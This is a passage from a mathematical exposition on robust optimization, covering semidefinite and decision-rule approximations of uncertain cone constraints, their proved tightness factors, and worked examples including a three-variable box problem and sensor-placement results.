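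| Second-order cone, shared data | exact, one copy per scenario | exact for an ellipsoid, with a larger semidefinite form | hard |
| Semidefinite, one unstructured block | exact, one copy per scenario | exact for a limit on the largest singular value | hard |
| Semidefinite, general data | exact, one copy per scenario | hard | hard |

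## Semidefinite approximations with a proved limit on their conservatism

When two or more quadratic inequalities describe the uncertainty set, the S-lemma is no longer exact, but its multipliers still give a safe approximation. For several common uncertainty sets, the conservatism of this approximation has a proved limit. For a box, the tightness factor is at most $\pi/2$ in any dimension.

### One multiplier for each ellipsoid

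Take the second-order cone constraint of the previous section. Duality handles the data on the right as before, which leaves

$$\|p+\rho P\zeta\|_2\le\tau\quad\text{for all }\zeta\text{ with }\zeta^\top Q_k\zeta\le 1,\quad k=1,\dots,K .$$

Each $Q_k$ is positive semidefinite, and their sum is positive definite, so the set is bounded. The set is an intersection of ellipsoids centred at the nominal data, and some of these ellipsoids may be infinitely long in certain directions. The set is a box when the only nonzero entry of each $Q_k$ is a 1 in the $k$th diagonal position, so the inequalities are $\zeta_k^2\le 1$.

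Give each ellipsoid a multiplier $\lambda_k\ge 0$ and require

$$\tau-\tfrac1\tau\|p+\rho P\zeta\|_2^2\;\ge\;\sum_k\lambda_k\big(1-\zeta^\top Q_k\zeta\big)\quad\text{for all }\zeta .$$

Inside the uncertainty set every term on the right is nonnegative, so the left side is too, and the constraint holds. The same two steps as for one ellipsoid (collecting terms, then taking the Schur complement) turn this requirement into

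$$\begin{pmatrix}\tau-\sum_k\lambda_k&0&p^\top\\0&\sum_k\lambda_kQ_k&\rho P^\top\\p&\rho P&\tau I\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

For a box, the middle block is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. Nemirovski applies this case to antenna and filter design by least squares. The designer chooses weights $x_j$, but the hardware produces $(1+\zeta_j)x_j$, where each relative error satisfies $|\zeta_j| \le \rho$. Column $j$ of $P$ is then $x_j$ times a known vector, so $P$ is linear in $x$ and a solver can choose the weights and the multipliers together.

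Ben-Tal and colleagues proved that the tightness factor of this approximation is 1 for one ellipsoid, at most $\pi/2\approx1.57$ for a box, and in general at most

$$\vartheta=\sqrt{2\ln\Big(6\sum_k\operatorname{rank}Q_k\Big)} .$$

Ten full-dimensional ellipsoids in 50 dimensions have ranks summing to 500, which gives a factor of 4.0. A thousand full-dimensional ellipsoids in a thousand dimensions give 5.6. According to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, later results on large deviations of random vectors improve the general factor to a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(K+1)}$, which depends on the number of ellipsoids but not on their dimension. The two do not give the constant, so calculating a numerical factor still requires the older formula.

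Some conservatism is unavoidable in a tractable approximation when the uncertainty set is a box. Ben-Tal and colleagues cite a result by Håstad that approximating the maximum of a convex quadratic form over a box to within about 5% is NP-hard.

### An example with three variables

Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ each lie between $-1$ and $1$, and we want the greatest length of the vector $(a-b,\;b-c,\;c-a)$. This is the triangle example from the first section with squares in place of absolute values. Again some corner of the box, where every variable is $-1$ or $1$, attains the maximum. At a corner, the length is zero if all three variables are equal. Otherwise one differs from the other two, and the length is $\sqrt{0+4+4}=\sqrt8\approx2.83$.

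To find the semidefinite bound, write the squared length as

$$(a-b)^2+(b-c)^2+(c-a)^2=3(a^2+b^2+c^2)-(a+b+c)^2 .$$

The right side is at most $3a^2+3b^2+3c^2$, and so at most 9. This argument uses a multiplier of 3 for each of the inequalities $a^2\le1$, $b^2\le1$ and $c^2\le1$. No other multipliers give a smaller bound. The problem is symmetric in the three variables, so we can replace any valid multipliers by their average without changing the bound, and equal multipliers below 3 fail when $a+b+c=0$. The bound on the length is therefore 3. Bounding each of the three differences separately by 2 would give only $\sqrt{12}\approx3.46$.

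The gap between 3 and 2.83 arises because the approximation treats the products $ab$, $bc$ and $ca$ too loosely. It allows each of them to equal $-\tfrac12$ while the squares equal 1, as if $a$, $b$ and $c$ were three unit vectors in a plane at angles of 120 degrees and the products were their inner products. Three numbers cannot do this, because every point of the box satisfies

$$ab+bc+ca\ge-1 .$$

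To see why, note that the left side is linear in each variable separately, so its minimum is at a corner, where it equals 3 if the signs agree and $-1$ if they do not. The three vectors would give $-1.5$. Adding the inequality closes the gap:

$$2(a^2+b^2+c^2)-2(ab+bc+ca)\;\le\;6+2\;=\;8 .$$

In multiplier terms, each square now has weight 2 and the new inequality has weight 2.

Inequalities of this kind do not always tighten the bound. For all pairwise differences of $n$ variables, the same calculation gives a semidefinite bound of $n^2$ on the squared length. The true maximum is $n^2$ when $n$ is even and $n^2-1$ when $n$ is odd. With five variables, the bound is 25 and the true maximum is 24. Every product in the solution of the approximation equals $-\tfrac14$, so any three add up to $-\tfrac34$. This solution already satisfies the inequality for every triple of variables, so adding those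 inequalities leaves the bound at 25.

### Why random signs prove the general factor

The proof for several ellipsoids converts a solution of the approximation into an actual perturbation that is only slightly too large. Ben-Tal and colleagues call this result the approximate S-lemma.

Replacing $p$ by $tp$, where $t$ is a new variable with $t^2\le1$, does not change the worst case, because the length is convex in $t$ and the uncertainty set is symmetric. The squared length is then a pure quadratic form $y^\top Ry$ in $y=(t,\zeta)$, and each ellipsoid becomes a condition $y^\top R_ky\le1$. By semidefinite duality, the best bound provable with multipliers equals the largest value of $\operatorname{Tr}(RX)$ over matrices $X\succeq0$ that satisfy $\operatorname{Tr}(R_kX)\le1$ for every $k$ and the matching condition for $t$. This problem is a relaxation, meaning a maximisation over a larger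 and easier set. A vector $y$ corresponds to the matrix $X=yy^\top$, but the relaxation also allows matrices of higher rank, such as the one with the three vectors at 120 degrees.

Let $X$ be the best such matrix and $S$ its value. The proof then takes four steps.

1. Write $X=VV^\top$, choosing $V$ so that $V^\top RV$ is diagonal. The diagonal entries add up to $S$.
2. Set $y=Vu$, where each entry of $u$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Since $u_i^2=1$, the value $y^\top Ry$ is exactly $S$ for every choice of signs.
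3. The quantity $y^\top R_ky$ is at most 1 on average. The probability that it exceeds $\vartheta^2$ is at most $2\operatorname{rank}(Q_k)\,e^{-\vartheta^2/2}$.
4. The probability that $|t|\le1$ is at least $\tfrac13$.

If the probabilities in step 3 add up to less than $\tfrac13$, some choice of signs meets all the conditions at once. The sum reaches $\tfrac13$ when $\vartheta^2=2\ln\big(6\sum_k\operatorname{rank}Q_k\big)$, which gives the stated factor. The corresponding $\zeta$ lies in the uncertainty set enlarged $\vartheta$ times, and $\|tp+\rho P\zeta\|_2^2=S$. If the approximation rejects a decision at level $\rho$, then $S>\tau^2$, so either $\zeta$ or $-\zeta$ violates the true constraint at level $\vartheta\rho$.

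The 6 in the formula comes from the probability $\tfrac13$ in step 4. This probability cannot be raised above $\tfrac12$ in general, because two random signs with equal weights already give $\tfrac12$. A sharper estimate could at best replace the 6 by a 4, which would barely change the bound because the constant is inside a logarithm and a square root. For a box in 50 dimensions the general formula gives 3.4, so the much smaller factor $\pi/2$ needs a different proof.

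### Squared length, length and perturbation level

A factor of $\pi/2$ can apply to different quantities, such as a length or its square. The random-sign argument shows that the semidefinite bound on the squared length is at most $\vartheta^2$ times the true maximum, so the bound on the length is at most $\vartheta$ times the true maximum length. With ten ellipsoids in 50 dimensions, the bound on the squared length could be too large by a factor of up to 16, and the bound on the length by a factor of up to 4.

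For a box, Nesterov proved that the bound on the squared length is at most $\pi/2$ times the true maximum. The bound on the length is therefore at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ times the true maximum length. In the three-variable example, these ratios are $9/8=1.125$ and about 1.06. The nominal vector $p$ is zero in that example, so the length is proportional to the perturbation level, and the tightness factor is also about 1.06.

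When $p$ is not zero, the factors on the length and on the level can differ greatly. Suppose the nominal length is 0.9, the limit is 1, and perturbations at level $\rho$ raise the length to $0.9+\rho$. The constraint holds up to $\rho=0.1$, but a bound that overestimates every length by 5% certifies it only up to about $\rho=0.052$. A factor of 1.05 on the length thus becomes a factor of about 1.9 on the level. The limit of $\pi/2$ on the level for a box therefore does not follow from Nesterov's theorem.

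Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *On Tractable Approximations of Uncertain Linear Matrix Inequalities Affected by Interval Uncertainty*, derive Nesterov's theorem from a result about perturbation levels. They write the problem of maximising a squared length as an uncertain semidefinite constraint. The largest safe perturbation level is the reciprocal of the maximum squared length, so a factor on the level is also a factor on the squared length. The meaning of a constant from this literature therefore depends on which quantity it multiplies.

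### Semidefinite constraints with several uncertain blocks

The result they use is the matrix cube theorem, which concerns semidefinite constraints with several independent blocks of uncertain data:

$$A_0+\sum_j\big(L_j^\top\Delta_jR_j+R_j^\top\Delta_j^\top L_j\big)\succeq0\quad\text{whenever }\|\Delta_j\|\le\rho\text{ for every }j .$$

As before, $\|\Delta_j\|$ is the largest singular value, and $A_0$ and $R_j$ may be affine in the decision $x$. A full block can be any matrix whose norm is within its limit. A scalar block has the form $\delta_jI$, where the unknown number $\delta_j$ appears $\mu_j$ times on the diagonal, as can happen when an uncertain mass enters several equations of a mechanical system. If all blocks are scalar, the possible matrices form the image of a box, and the problem is to check whether every matrix in that image is positive semidefinite.

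The S-lemma handles one full block exactly. With several blocks, the approximation gives each of them its own matrix $Y_j$, which must outweigh anything that block can subtract:

$$\begin{pmatrix}Y_j-\lambda_jL_j^\top L_j&R_j^\top\\R_j&\lambda_jI\end{pmatrix}\succeq0\ \text{ (full blocks)},\qquad Y_j\pm\big(L_j^\top R_j+R_j^\top L_j\big)\succeq0\ \text{ (scalar blocks)},$$

$$A_0-\rho\sum_jY_j\succeq0 .$$

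This system is safe because block $j$ can lower $v^\top A_0v$ by at most $\rho\,v^\top Y_jv$ for every $v$. Its conservatism comes from requiring the same $Y_j$ for all $v$. For a scalar block with $B_j=L_j^\top R_j+R_j^\top L_j$, the worst effect at $v$ is $\rho\,|v^\top B_jv|$, and the approximation replaces the absolute value by a quadratic form that is at least as large everywhere. For example, it replaces $2|v_1v_2|$ by $\lambda v_1^2+v_2^2/\lambda$ with $\lambda>0$. The two are equal only where $|v_2|=\lambda|v_1|$, and different blocks may need different values of $\lambda$ for equality at the same $v$.

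*Extended Matrix Cube Theorems with Applications to μ-Theory in Control* (Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos, 2003) proves that the tightness factor is at most $\pi/2$ if no scalar block repeats its unknown number, regardless of the number and sizes of the full blocks. If the largest scalar block has size $\mu=2$, the factor is at most 2, and for any larger $\mu$ it is at most $\pi\sqrt\mu/2$. For complex data, which arise in control theory, the factor for full blocks falls to $4/\pi\approx1.27$.

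The proof for scalar blocks uses random Gaussian vectors instead of random signs. If the approximation fails at level $\rho$, duality provides a matrix $U\succeq0$ for which

$$\rho\sum_j\big\|U^{1/2}B_jU^{1/2}\big\|_1>\operatorname{Tr}\big(U^{1/2}A_0U^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. Draw a vector $\xi$ of independent standard normal numbers and set $v=U^{1/2}\xi$. The average of $v^\top A_0v$ is the right side. The average of $|v^\top B_jv|$ is at least $\|U^{1/2}B_jU^{1/2}\|_1$ divided by a number $\vartheta$ that depends only on the rank of $B_j$. So at level $\vartheta\rho$ the perturbations outweigh $v^\top A_0v$ on average, which means that they do so for at least one $v$.

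The constant $\pi/2$ comes from the case of rank 2. Positive and negative eigenvalues partly cancel inside the absolute value, and the cancellation is greatest when the eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The quantity being averaged is then $\tfrac12|\xi_1^2-\xi_2^2|$. Factoring $\xi_1^2-\xi_2^2$ as $(\xi_1-\xi_2)(\xi_1+\xi_2)$ shows that this equals $|s|\,|t|$ for two independent standard normal variables $s$ and $t$, so its average is $2/\pi$. If every $B_j$ has rank 1, nothing cancels and the approximation is exact.

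The factor for a cone constraint with box data now follows. The constraint $\|p+\rho P\zeta\|_2\le\tau$ is equivalent to

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tau&(p+\rho P\zeta)^\top\\p+\rho P\zeta&\tau I\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,$$

and each $\zeta_k$ changes only the first row and first column, by a matrix of rank at most 2.

### An application to stability

Engineers often know the matrix $A$ of a linear system $\dot z=Az$ only up to an interval for each entry, and the entries may also vary over time. The system is stable if a single positive definite matrix $X$ makes $AX+XA^\top$ negative definite for every possible $A$. Such an $X$ defines a quadratic Lyapunov function, a measure of energy that decreases along every trajectory. Changing one entry of $A$ changes $AX+XA^\top$ by a matrix of rank at most 2, so the approximation finds the largest uncertainty level at which such an $X$ exists to within a factor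 of $\pi/2$. If the largest interval half-width it certifies is 0.10, no common $X$ exists beyond 0.157, although the system may still be stable there. Some designs also require the eigenvalues of $A$ to lie in a sector of the complex plane. Each entry then contributes a matrix of rank up to 4, and the factor is 2.

With a separate matrix $Y_j$ for every uncertain entry, the approximation for a system with 20 states and 400 uncertain entries has 84,210 unknowns. When each block has the form $ab^\top+ba^\top$, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that a single positive number $\lambda$ can replace $Y_j$, because the best choices of $Y_j$ all have the form $\lambda aa^\top+bb^\top/\lambda$. This reduces the number of unknowns to 820 without making the approximation more conservative. However, it requires one larger matrix inequality, of order 420, most of whose entries are zero.

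### Later work on the constants

Helton, Klep and colleagues (2014), in *Dilations, Linear Matrix Inequalities, the Matrix Cube Problem and Beta Distributions*, settled how good these constants are. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had defined the factor for perturbation matrices of rank $r$ as the solution of a small minimisation problem. They solved it for small ranks and otherwise used the estimate $\pi\sqrt r/2$. Helton and colleagues found the exact value for every even rank,

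$$\vartheta(r)=\frac{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma(1+r/4)}{\Gamma(1/2+r/4)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. When $r$ is a multiple of 4, $1/\vartheta(r)$ is the probability of exactly $r/4$ heads in $r/2$ tosses of a fair coin. For $r=8$ that is two heads in four tosses, or $\tfrac38$, so the factor is $\tfrac83$.

| Largest rank of a perturbation matrix | Exact factor | Estimate $\pi\sqrt r/2$ |
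|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.14 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 4.44 |
| 100 | 8.91 | 15.71 |

A scalar block of size $\mu$ gives a matrix of rank at most $2\mu$, so the exact factor for $\mu=3$ is $\vartheta(6)=3\pi/4\approx2.36$, compared with the estimate of 2.72.

They also proved that no factor smaller than $\vartheta(r)$ is valid for all matrix cube problems of rank $r$, even when the matrices are only $r\times r$. A smaller factor therefore requires a different approximation or a narrower class of problems. For example, their theorem does not rule out a smaller factor for cone constraints with box data, because those produce only matrices of a special form.

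The good constants depend on the shape of the uncertainty set. Helton and colleagues show that for semidefinite constraints whose $g$ uncertain numbers range over a Euclidean ball, the worst-case factor of the corresponding relaxation is exactly $g$. A ball is the easy case for second-order cone constraints, but for general semidefinite constraints the guarantee is far weaker for a ball than for a box with low-rank perturbations.

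### Proved factors and actual gaps

A tightness factor bounds the gap on the worst instance but does not predict the gap on a typical one. For the pairwise differences of $n$ variables, the semidefinite bound is exact for every even $n$, and for odd $n$ the relative gap shrinks as $n$ grows. The theorem guarantees the same factor of $\pi/2$ on the squared length for every $n$.

A large factor may also reflect a weak proof. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos find that their approximation for $k$ independent scalar unknowns is identical to an older one, which had a proved factor of $\sqrt k$. With 16 unknowns and perturbation matrices of rank 2, the old proof gives a factor of 4 and the new one gives 1.57 for the same system of inequalities. The old result is still better when there are few unknowns and the matrices have high rank. With three unknowns, it gives a factor of at most $\sqrt3\approx1.73$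 even if the matrices have rank 100. It can therefore be misleading to rank two methods by their proved factors, or to assume that a method without one is loose. The approximations built from linear decision rules, discussed next, often have no proved factor.

Rounding the semidefinite solution to an actual perturbation gives a lower bound on the true maximum, which limits how large the gap can be on a particular problem. In the three-variable example, this means drawing three normal numbers with variance 1 and pairwise correlation $-\tfrac12$ and keeping only their signs. The three numbers always add up to zero, so their signs are never all equal, and every draw gives a corner where the length is $\sqrt8 \approx 2.83$. The true maximum therefore lies between 2.83 and 3, whereas the guarantee alone places it between 2.39 and 3.

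When there is also a decision to optimise, one can solve a second problem whose constraint is too permissive. *Extending the Scope of Robust Quadratic Optimization* (Marandi, Ben-Tal and colleagues, 2017) derives inner and outer approximations for quadratic constraints that are convex in an uncertain matrix. The inner approximation is safe, while the outer one accepts every robust decision and possibly some others. The true robust optimal value lies between the optimal values of the two problems, so their difference bounds how far the safe solution's objective value can be from the robust optimum. A tightness factor does not give this bound, because a small change in the perturbation level can change the objective a lot in one problem and hardly at all in another.

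## Approximations built from decision rules and products of constraints

A semidefinite approximation replaces a second-order cone constraint with a matrix inequality, which takes a solver considerably more work to handle. If the uncertainty set is a polyhedron, affine decision rules give a safe approximation that uses only second-order cone constraints. This approximation is nearly exact in many problems, but it has no constant tightness factor and can be very loose in symmetric problems.

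### From uncertain data to a dual vector

*Robust Optimization for Models with Uncertain Second-Order Cone and Semidefinite Programming Constraints* (Zhen, de Ruiter and colleagues, 2022) treats polyhedral uncertainty sets. For a second-order cone constraint, the requirement is

$$a(x)^\top z+\|A(x)z+b(x)\|_2\le c(x)\quad\text{for all } z\in Z=\{z\ge 0:\ Dz\le d\},$$

where $a$, $A$, $b$ and $c$ are affine in the decision $x$. Any bounded polyhedron has this form after a shift. The term $a(x)^\top z$ is the uncertain part of the right side, moved to the left, so the two sides may share data without any extra work. In his 2018 talk, den Hertog derives the approximation in four steps.

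1. Write the length as a maximum over vectors $w$ in the unit ball. The constraint becomes $a(x)^\top z+w^\top(A(x)z+b(x))\le c(x)$ for every $w$ in the ball and every $z\in Z$.
2. Fix $w$. Finding the worst $z$ is now a linear problem, and by duality its value is the smallest $d^\top\lambda$ over all $\lambda\ge 0$ with $D^\top\lambda\ge a(x)+A(x)^\top w$.
3. Therefore $x$ is robust exactly when, for every $w$ in the unit ball, some $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies
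$$d^\top\lambda+b(x)^\top w\le c(x),\qquad D^\top\lambda\ge a(x)+A(x)^\top w .$$
4. Restrict $\lambda$ to affine functions of $w$, so that $\lambda=u+Vw$, and let the solver choose $u$ and $V$ together with $x$.

The first three steps are exact. They eliminate the original data $z$, make $w$ the uncertain quantity, and leave every inequality linear in $w$ and $\lambda$. Researchers call the result an adjustable problem because $\lambda$ can be chosen after $w$ is known. This problem is still as hard as the original constraint, and all the conservatism comes from the fourth step.

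With an affine rule, each inequality is linear in $w$ and must hold over the unit ball. The worst case of a linear function over the unit ball is the length of its coefficient vector, so the conditions become

$$d^\top u+\|V^\top d+b(x)\|_2\le c(x),$$
$$a_i(x)+\|A_i(x)-V^\top D_i\|_2\le D_i^\top u\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad \|V_j\|_2\le u_j\ \text{ for each } j,$$

where $A_i$ and $D_i$ are the $i$th columns of $A$ and $D$, and $V_j$ is the $j$th row of $V$. These are second-order cone constraints, like the original, but there are more of them. With 50 uncertain numbers in a box and a vector of length 50, one uncertain constraint becomes 101 certain ones with 2,550 new variables.

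For example, the vector $(1,\,z-1)$ with $z$ between 0 and 2 has greatest length $\sqrt2$, reached at both ends of the interval. The exact multiplier $\lambda=\max(0,w_2)$ has a kink, so it is not affine. The affine rule $\lambda=(\sqrt2-w_1+w_2)/2$ is at least as large everywhere on the unit ball and equals the exact multiplier at the two worst directions, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The resulting bound is $\sqrt2$, which is exact. Affine rules also give an exact bound whenever $Z$ is a simplex, a set with one more corner than it has dimensions, although in that case one could also just list the corners.

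### The column-by-column bound

Bertsimas and Sim had proposed a simpler approximation in 2006. For nonnegative $z$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|A(x)z+b(x)\|_2\le\sum_i z_i\|A_i(x)\|_2+\|b(x)\|_2 .$$

The right side is linear in $z$, so duality handles it for nearly any convex uncertainty set, polyhedral or not. If $z_i$ can be negative, $|z_i|$ replaces $z_i$. For a polyhedron of nonnegative data, this is the approximation above with $V=0$, so $\lambda$ does not depend on $w$. In the example with $(1,\,z-1)$, if deviations are measured from the midpoint $z=1$, the column-by-column bound is $1+1=2$, while the affine rule gives $\sqrt2$.

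In this bound $z$ remains the uncertain quantity, so one can estimate how often the constraint fails when the data fall outside $Z$. *Robust convex optimization: A new perspective that unifies and extends* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and colleagues, 2023) derives such estimates. Suppose the errors are independent, have mean zero and lie between $-1$ and $1$. If the data are shifted to be nonnegative and the bound covers all errors in a ball of radius 3, the constraint fails with probability at most $e^{-9/2}$, or about 1.1%, however many errors there are. The version with absolute values has a much weaker general guarantee. With 100 errors, it gives no information until the radius exceeds 10, and a ball of that radius already contains every possible error. Bertsimas and Sim give better constants for particular functions.

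### A symmetric example and a lopsided one

In the length example of the previous section, $a$, $b$ and $c$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and we want the greatest length of $(a-b,\;b-c,\;c-a)$. The true value is 2.83 and the semidefinite bound is 3. For a fixed $w$, the worst $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all $1$ or $-1$, and the inner product with $w$ is

$$|w_1-w_3|+|w_2-w_1|+|w_3-w_2| .$$

Affine rules replace each absolute value with an affine function that is at least as large everywhere on the unit ball. If $y(w)$ is such a function for $|w_1-w_3|$, then so is $y(-w)$, because changing the sign of $w$ leaves both the ball and the absolute value unchanged. Their average is the constant $y(0)$, so $y(0)$ must be at least $\sqrt2$, the largest value of $|w_1-w_3|$ on the ball. Adding the three terms at $w=0$ gives a bound of at least $3\sqrt2\approx4.24$, which constant functions attain.

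This equals the column-by-column bound, since each of the three columns has length $\sqrt2$. It is worse than bounding the three differences separately, which gave 3.46. Letting $\lambda$ depend on $w$ does not improve the bound here, because the box and the ball are both symmetric and the nominal vector is zero.

The loss from using affine rules can grow without limit as the dimension increases. If the uncertain vector is $z$ itself, with 100 entries between $-1$ and $1$, its maximum length is 10, but the same argument gives an affine-rule bound of 100. In $n$ dimensions the tightness factor is $\sqrt n$, whereas the semidefinite approximation is exact for this vector.

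The affine bound approaches the true value as the nominal vector gets longer relative to the perturbations. Adding 10 to the first component of the length example gives the vector $(10+a-b,\;b-c,\;c-a)$, whose greatest length is $\sqrt{148}\approx12.17$. The column-by-column bound is 14.24, but an affine rule gives a bound of at most 12.22. Because of the new term $10w_1$, the worst $w$ points almost along the first axis. An affine rule can be accurate near that direction and loose elsewhere, where $10w_1$ is smaller and leaves slack. This effect explains much of the difference between the poor result for the symmetric example and the excellent results that researchers report in applications.

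### Regression, sensors and ellipsoids

Den Hertog reports results for robust regression on a diabetes dataset with 442 observations and 10 features. The task is to minimise the worst-case length of the residual when up to $\Gamma$ features contain errors. For each $\Gamma$ from 1 to 9, affine rules took at most half a second, and the gap to a computed lower bound was 0.0%. The worst-case residual rose only from 938.9 to 951.7 as $\Gamma$ increased, so the errors had little effect relative to the length of the nominal residual, and the conditions favoured affine rules.

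A sensor-placement problem gave similar results. Some sensors have fixed positions that are known only approximately, and the aim is to place the other nodes of the network to minimise the worst-case total length of the links.

| Sensors with uncertain positions | Affine-rule value | Lower bound | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 149.5 | 149.4 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 392.0 | 391.9 | 59.4 |
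| 70 | 762.9 | 762.9 | 193.3 |

The gap never exceeds about half a percent, and a single scenario was enough to compute each lower bound. But seven times as many sensors took about 550 times as long, so large problems are slow to solve even though each constraint takes little computation.

Zhen and colleagues also look for the smallest-volume ellipsoid that contains a given polytope. The ellipsoid $\{z : \|Xz+b\|_2\le1\}$ contains the polytope when the inequality holds for every $z$ in the polytope, so the polytope is the uncertainty set and $X$ and $b$ are the decisions. For this problem they used quadratic decision rules and Fourier–Motzkin elimination as well as affine rules, and they report that the approach compares well with the leading alternative, which is based on copositive matrices (matrices whose quadratic form is nonnegative on nonnegative vectors).

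A square shows why affine rules may not be enough for this problem. The smallest ellipse around the square with corners $(\pm1,\pm1)$ is a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. Affine rules require the lengths of the two columns of $X$ to add up to at most 1 for a centred ellipse. The smallest ellipse that meets this condition is a circle of radius 2, which has twice the area. For a cube in 10 dimensions, affine rules give an ellipsoid with 100,000 times the minimum volume. Real polytopes are usually less symmetric, but the solver always places the ellipsoid around the middle of the polytope in this problem, so there is no long nominal vector to reduce the error.

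### Rules that are better than affine

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes the adjustable variables one at a time without any approximation. If a variable has five lower bounds and four upper bounds, the method deletes it and requires every lower bound to be at most every upper bound, which replaces nine inequalities with twenty. Removing every variable this way can produce a huge number of inequalities, so a practical compromise is to eliminate a few variables and use affine rules for the rest.

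Quadratic rules let $\lambda$ depend on products of the entries of $w$. In the length example, we can use the fact that $|t|\le(1+t^2)/2$ for every number $t$. Applied to all three absolute values, this gives

$$\tfrac32+\tfrac12\big[(w_1-w_3)^2+(w_2-w_1)^2+(w_3-w_2)^2\big]\le\tfrac32+\tfrac32\|w\|_2^2\le3 ,$$

which is the semidefinite bound. No quadratic rule gives less than 3 here. The price is that a quadratic inequality over the unit ball needs the S-lemma, so the conditions on the rule are matrix inequalities again.

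Affine rules for an uncertain semidefinite constraint are closely related. Suppose $A_0+\sum_j\zeta_jB_j$ must have no negative eigenvalue whenever each $|\zeta_j|\le\rho$. The dual variable is now a matrix $W\succeq0$ with trace 1, and the requirement becomes

$$\operatorname{Tr}(WA_0)-\rho\sum_j|\operatorname{Tr}(WB_j)|\ge0\quad\text{for every such } W .$$

On this set of matrices, every affine function of $W$ has the form $\operatorname{Tr}(WY)$ for some symmetric $Y$. Such a function is at least $|\operatorname{Tr}(WB_j)|$ on the whole set exactly when $Y+B_j$ and $Y-B_j$ are both positive semidefinite. Affine rules therefore give the same conditions on the matrices $Y_j$ as the approximation for scalar blocks in the previous section, and the tightness factors of that approximation apply here too.

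The way we write a constraint therefore affects the quality of an affine rule. In the length example, affine rules give 4.24 if we keep the cone constraint and 3 if we first rewrite it as a matrix inequality. The matrix form is more flexible because an affine function of the matrix $W$ corresponds to a quadratic function of a vector.

### Constraints other than lengths

The only property of the length used in the derivation is that it is a maximum of linear functions. *Tractable approximation of hard uncertain optimization problems* (Roos, den Hertog and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to general convex functions by using the formula

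$$h(s)=\max_w\{s^\top w-h^*(w)\},$$

where $h^*$ is the conjugate of $h$. For a length, $h^*$ is zero on the unit ball and infinite outside it, which gives the maximum over $w$ used above. For $h(s)=\log(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$, the vector $w$ consists of two nonnegative weights adding up to 1, and $h^*(w)=w_1\log w_1+w_2\log w_2$.

The rule for $\lambda$ may then depend on $w$ and on one extra variable that tracks $h^*(w)$. Working out the worst case gives constraints with terms of the form $t\,h(y/t)$ with $t>0$, which are jointly convex in $y$ and $t$ whenever $h$ is convex. Roos and colleagues list convex quadratics, norms, sums of maxima, log-sum-exp functions and negative entropy among the constraint functions they can treat. For non-polyhedral uncertainty sets, they use constant rules, which are more conservative.

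If $h$ is the maximum of several linear functions and the uncertainty set is a polyhedron, affine rules are exact. The vector $w$ then ranges over a simplex of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and each corner puts all the weight on one linear function. Choosing the best $\lambda$ at each corner and taking weighted averages in between gives an affine function of $w$. Since all the conditions are linear, they hold everywhere if they hold at the corners. This result is not very useful by itself, because we could instead impose a separate constraint for each linear function.

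The property is lost when several maxima are added. For the triangle in the first section, affine rules give a bound of 6, no better than the simple bound there, although the worst case is 4.

### Multiplying constraints

Bertsimas, den Hertog and colleagues reach these approximations by another route, which also produces tighter ones. They introduce a matrix $M$ for the product $wz^\top$ of the two unknown vectors, so that a cone constraint becomes

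$$a(x)^\top z+\operatorname{Tr}\big(A(x)^\top M\big)+b(x)^\top w\le c(x)$$

for all $z\in Z$, all $w$ in the unit ball and $M=wz^\top$. The constraint is now linear in the uncertain quantities $(w,z,M)$. Their set, which the paper calls $\Theta$, is not convex because of the equation $M=wz^\top$. Replacing $\Theta$ by a larger convex set gives a safe approximation, and the aim is to make that set as small as possible.

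To find conditions on $M$, they multiply known inequalities. Let $r_k$ be the $k$th row of $D$, written as a column, so that $d_k-r_k^\top z\ge0$ throughout $Z$. Multiplying $\|w\|_2\le1$ by this nonnegative number gives

$$\|d_kw-Mr_k\|_2\le d_k-r_k^\top z ,$$

because $(r_k^\top z)\,w=Mr_k$ when $M=wz^\top$. The result is a convex condition on $w$, $z$ and $M$ together that every true product satisfies. For a general convex function $h$, the method also uses a variable $w_0\ge h^*(w)$ and its product with $z$.

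The hierarchy has four levels, $\Theta\subseteq\Theta_3\subseteq\Theta_2\subseteq\Theta_1\subseteq\Theta_0$, and each level adds further products.

| Set | Products included | Earlier method that gives the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| $\Theta_0$ | none | none |
| $\Theta_1$ | linear inequalities on $z$ times all constraints on $w$ | affine rules, if $Z$ is a polyhedron; the column-by-column bound, if $h$ scales like a norm and $z\ge0$ supplies the only linear inequalities |
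| $\Theta_2$ | also linear inequalities on $w$ times nonlinear constraints on $z$ | none |
| $\Theta_3$ | also nonlinear constraints on $z$ times nonlinear constraints on $w$ | for quadratic constraints with ellipsoids, the S-lemma bounds, once a matrix inequality is added |

At level $\Theta_0$, nothing connects $M$ to $w$ and $z$, so only decisions for which the uncertain data have no effect are feasible in the approximation. $\Theta_1$ is the first useful level. By duality, the $\Theta_1$ bound for a polyhedron equals the bound from affine decision rules, with the entries of $u$ and $V$ as the multipliers of the product constraints.

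In the length example, this level allows the columns of $M$ to point in different directions, whereas in a true product $wz^\top$ they are all multiples of $w$. At the worst point, $w$ and $z$ are zero, and the only condition left on $M$ is that each column have length at most 1. Each of the three columns can then point along a different column of the data matrix, which gives a total of $3\sqrt2$.

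An optional matrix inequality restores part of this connection. It uses two more matrices, $W$ for $ww^\top$ and $S$ for $zz^\top$, and requires

$$\begin{pmatrix}W&M&w\\M^\top&S&z\\w^\top&z^\top&1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

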